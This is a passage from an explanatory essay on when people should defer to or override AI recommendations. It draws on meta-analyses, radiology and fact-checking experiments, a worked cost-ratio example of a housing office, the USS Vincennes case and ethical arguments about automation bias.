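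Some organisations tell people not to intervene. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick when a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft, but the flight computer sets the angle, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

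### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they expressed every difference in performance in standard deviations.

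People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 on average, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. That 0.23 shortfall is an average across different situations. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One of the experiments used the same set-up for several tasks, and two of them illustrate the split.

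| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but their analysis doesn't test it.

On the hotel reviews, people with AI scored 69%, while the AI alone scored 73%. People scored lower because they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected the AI's mistakes, by about four in every 100 reviews. Automation bias cannot explain the gap, since anyone who accepted every AI answer would have matched the AI's score. A safeguard that simply made people more independent would probably have lowered their score further.

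The problem seems to persist with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than the better of people alone and AI alone. The gap was 0.20 when eight outlying experiments were excluded.

AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI from another developer also checked samples, but the researchers warn that models from different developers may make similar mistakes. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, though the effect is in the same direction as in the 2024 result.

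Neither analysis compares people with and without a safeguard, so neither shows how much harm safeguards do. Both also combine very different tasks that researchers chose, so the averages are weak evidence about any particular workplace. Employers would do well to find out whether staff or the AI is better at the task before deciding how much to encourage staff to disagree with the AI.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. In those three, the two together did slightly better than the better of them alone, but the difference could easily be chance. The 2026 analysis found a clearer link between dividing the work and better results, although the experiments that divided it may also differ from the others in other respects.

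### Dividing cases between radiologists and AI

Another way to divide the work is to give some whole cases to the person and others to the AI. The best evidence for this comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The researchers judged the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists.

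The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their assessments on average. Their assessments did improve when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. They did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

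Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Marta would make the second mistake if she misread a smudged digit and took the software's identical reading as confirmation.

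This second mistake can push an estimate in the wrong direction. When the AI gave a condition a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although combining the two sources correctly would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case if a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

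That division depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the two sources. If training corrected those mistakes, many more cases should go to radiologists with AI. The calculation also covers only one condition at a time, while a real patient may have several, and it leaves out how radiologists' behaviour might change once they know that the AI handles the easy cases.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the same question in an online fact-checking experiment. People again gave the AI too little weight, and they made less effort when it was confident. The best policy the researchers found was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the rest to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing.

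The housing office could let the software decide files with clear payslips and incomes far from the threshold, and give Jonas the poor scans without a recommendation. With no recommendation to copy, he would need no reflection questions or warnings about automation bias. The office would still have to re-decide a random sample of the files the software decided, because otherwise nobody would see the ones it got wrong with high confidence.

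### When is a safeguard worth the errors it causes?

Suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects 10 of these but overrides 5 correct recommendations. The office then introduces a safeguard that makes her much more sceptical, so she corrects 30 errors but overrides 40 correct recommendations.

| | Machine errors missed | Mistaken overrides | Wrong decisions | Cost if a missed error is three times as bad |
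|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 50 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Reviewer without the safeguard | 40 | 5 | 45 | 125 |
| Reviewer with the safeguard | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The safeguard raises the number of wrong decisions from 45 to 60, which is more than the software would make alone. But if missing a machine error does three times as much harm as a mistaken override, it reduces the total cost from 125 to 100. The safeguard breaks even at a ratio of

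extra mistaken overrides / extra machine errors corrected = (40 − 5) / (30 − 10) = 1.75

Above 1.75 the safeguard is worth having, and below it the safeguard does more harm than good.

This threshold rises as the software improves. Suppose a new version gets only ten cases wrong, while the reviewer corrects the same share of errors and overrides the same share of correct recommendations as before. The safeguard now corrects four more errors but causes about 36 more mistaken overrides, so a missed error would have to be about nine times as bad as a mistaken override to justify it. An office should recalculate the threshold whenever it updates the software.

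The reviewer shouldn't set the cost ratio, because she may be thinking about which mistake would get her into trouble. Nor should the software company, which benefits from a low ratio because it makes accepting the software's recommendations look sensible. For a housing allowance, the council or ministry that answers to the public should set the ratio after hearing from tenants, and publish it before anyone sees the test results. A hospital could do the same with patients and doctors. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists' choices implied that they considered a missed diagnosis about twice as bad as a false alarm, but their patients might weigh the two mistakes differently.

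The ratio should reflect how much each mistake harms people, regardless of whether a person or a machine made it. If the software's errors are wrongful refusals and the reviewer's mistaken overrides are wrongful approvals, three to one may be reasonable, because wrongful refusals do more harm. But if the reviewer mistakenly overrides correct approvals, her errors are also wrongful refusals and do as much harm as the software's. The ratio then falls to one, and the safeguard makes things worse.

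### The Vincennes and the value of disagreement

Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system before shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Press accounts of the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), support a narrower claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the inquiry found the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing.

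A crew that rejects a correct identification needs better reasons to trust the system, while a crew that misreads correct data needs clearer displays. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays that show critical information about approaching targets, so the Pentagon apparently considered the displays part of the problem.

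On either account, Aegis had the right information and the crew reached a different conclusion. An auditor who took disagreement with the machine as a sign of careful oversight would have rated this crew well. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane was not joining the fight. Being more sceptical of Aegis would not have given him that evidence, but reading its altitude data accurately might have helped.

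Falling disagreement is not always a bad sign, either. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but mortality is too crude a measure to rule out a small increase in wrong diagnoses.

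### What average accuracy leaves out

The office can't tell from the 95% accuracy figure what the software's errors have in common. If a large employer changes the layout of its payslips and the software misreads the new one, the office may wrongly refuse 200 tenants for the same reason. A tired reviewer's errors are usually more scattered. If Marta catches the first misreading and reports it, she may help the other 199 tenants, so her correction is worth much more than one case in the cost calculation.

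Past accuracy is also a poor guide to new situations. A change in the rules on which income counts could make the software's record irrelevant. Fraudsters may submit forged payslips until the software accepts one, then use the same method on every application. A reviewer who looks for different signs of forgery than the software does makes this harder.

Finally, the software can work well on average but badly for one group. Suppose 900 applicants have regular wages and 100 do irregular gig work.

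| Applicants | Software's errors | Jonas's errors if he decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with regular wages | 18 | 90 |
| 100 with gig work | 32 | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 100 |

Jonas makes twice as many errors as the software overall, but less than a third as many on gig workers. If the software decides the regular files and Jonas decides the gig workers' files, 28 errors remain. Telling him to defer on every file because the software is better on average would leave 50 errors, most of them in the small group of gig workers.

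These are good reasons to check particular kinds of files and watch for clusters of errors, but not to suspect every recommendation. They also depend on people doing better where the software does badly, which an employer has to test. Jonas may find a gig worker's accounts just as hard to assess, or he may be prejudiced against gig workers himself.

### Is it wrong to defer to a better machine?

Deference could be wrong even if it leads to fewer errors. Jovchevski and colleagues argue this about strong automation bias, in which an operator has seen the evidence against a recommendation but follows it anyway. They say this interferes with the operator's agency and with the duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high.

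The agency argument is clearest if Jonas is sure that the payslip shows €1,780 but refuses anyway, because he then acts against his own belief about the case. If he is unsure, he can think, without contradiction, that the digit looks like a seven and that the software reads such scans better than he does. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this but reply that he must still be able to revise his trust in the software. They argue that someone who keeps giving up correct answers for wrong ones without ever trusting the software less may not be exercising that ability. They add that when an organisation makes disagreement burdensome, its staff may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

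The argument for protecting a reviewer's independent judgement is weak where the software reliably makes better decisions than the reviewer. A reviewer who knows the software's record, and would trust it less if that record got worse, is still thinking independently even if they accept every recommendation. Protecting the reviewer's agency is also a poor reason to expose the people affected by the decisions, such as tenants, to more errors.

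According to the argument from duty, the office keeps a person in the process so that someone considers the reasons for and against a decision in the tenant's case. If Jonas says only that the software is usually right, he gives a reason to trust it in general but no reason specific to her case. Jovchevski and colleagues think an error made by deferring to the software in this way is morally more troubling than the same error by a system that someone had openly authorised to decide.

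A system's general record can be a good reason to follow it in an individual case. A doctor who relies on a blood test over her own impression can tell the patient that the test is more accurate for people like him. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot check in a reasonable time, or at all. They add that human intervention may even be undesirable in such cases.

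People still have a duty not to ignore a specific reason for doubt. In one of their examples, a loan officer thinks a small-business applicant with irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. An AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that its data contain too few gig workers, but he follows it because it has usually been accurate. The AI's general record can't justify his decision, because he knows of a weakness that applies to this applicant.

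Their comparison with a system that openly decides also implies that, if Jonas has no specific reason to disagree and would always defer, keeping him in the process only makes it look as though a person judged the case. It would be more honest for his employer to say that the software decides, and to hold the people who chose it responsible for its errors.

### Automation with an appeal, or no advice at all

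Suppose the housing office lets the software decide, and 30 of its 50 errors are wrongful refusals. If half of those tenants appeal and the office corrects all 15 decisions, 35 errors remain, fewer than the reviewer left with or without the safeguard. Weighted three to one, the remaining errors total 105, slightly more than the 100 with the safeguard.

These figures leave out the harm to the 15 tenants waiting on appeals, and the appeals from people who don't qualify. The 15 who never appeal may be the ones who most need help, because of illness, poor language skills or fear of the authorities. The office could keep paying existing tenants until it decides an appeal, and recheck a random sample of all decisions to find errors that nobody appeals. If it mixes the appeals into that sample, whoever rechecks them won't know that the software refused them. In the EU, the office would also need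 one of the GDPR's exceptions for automated decisions.

Automation with a right of appeal suits decisions that have a clear right answer and can be reversed quickly. It doesn't suit missile strikes, which can't be reversed, or cancer diagnosis, where patients can't appeal a missed cancer they don't know about. Green's demand that agencies test human oversight before relying on it should apply to appeals too, because a rarely used appeal process, like a reviewer who never disagrees, does little to correct errors.

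Removing the advice makes sense if people decide better without it. In the experiment on mental health emergencies, people's decisions were unbiased until they received recommendations from a biased system. Removing the advice would be a bad choice for the housing office, where Jonas alone would make 100 errors instead of 50. The office could still use the software to request missing documents or enlarge a smudged payslip, since neither use involves recommending an answer.

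Some decisions also include a question that has no measurable right answer. A tool may predict more accurately than a judge whether a defendant will be arrested again, but nobody can show that it is more accurate about how much punishment he deserves. Its record of predicting arrests therefore gives the judge no reason to defer to it about the sentence.
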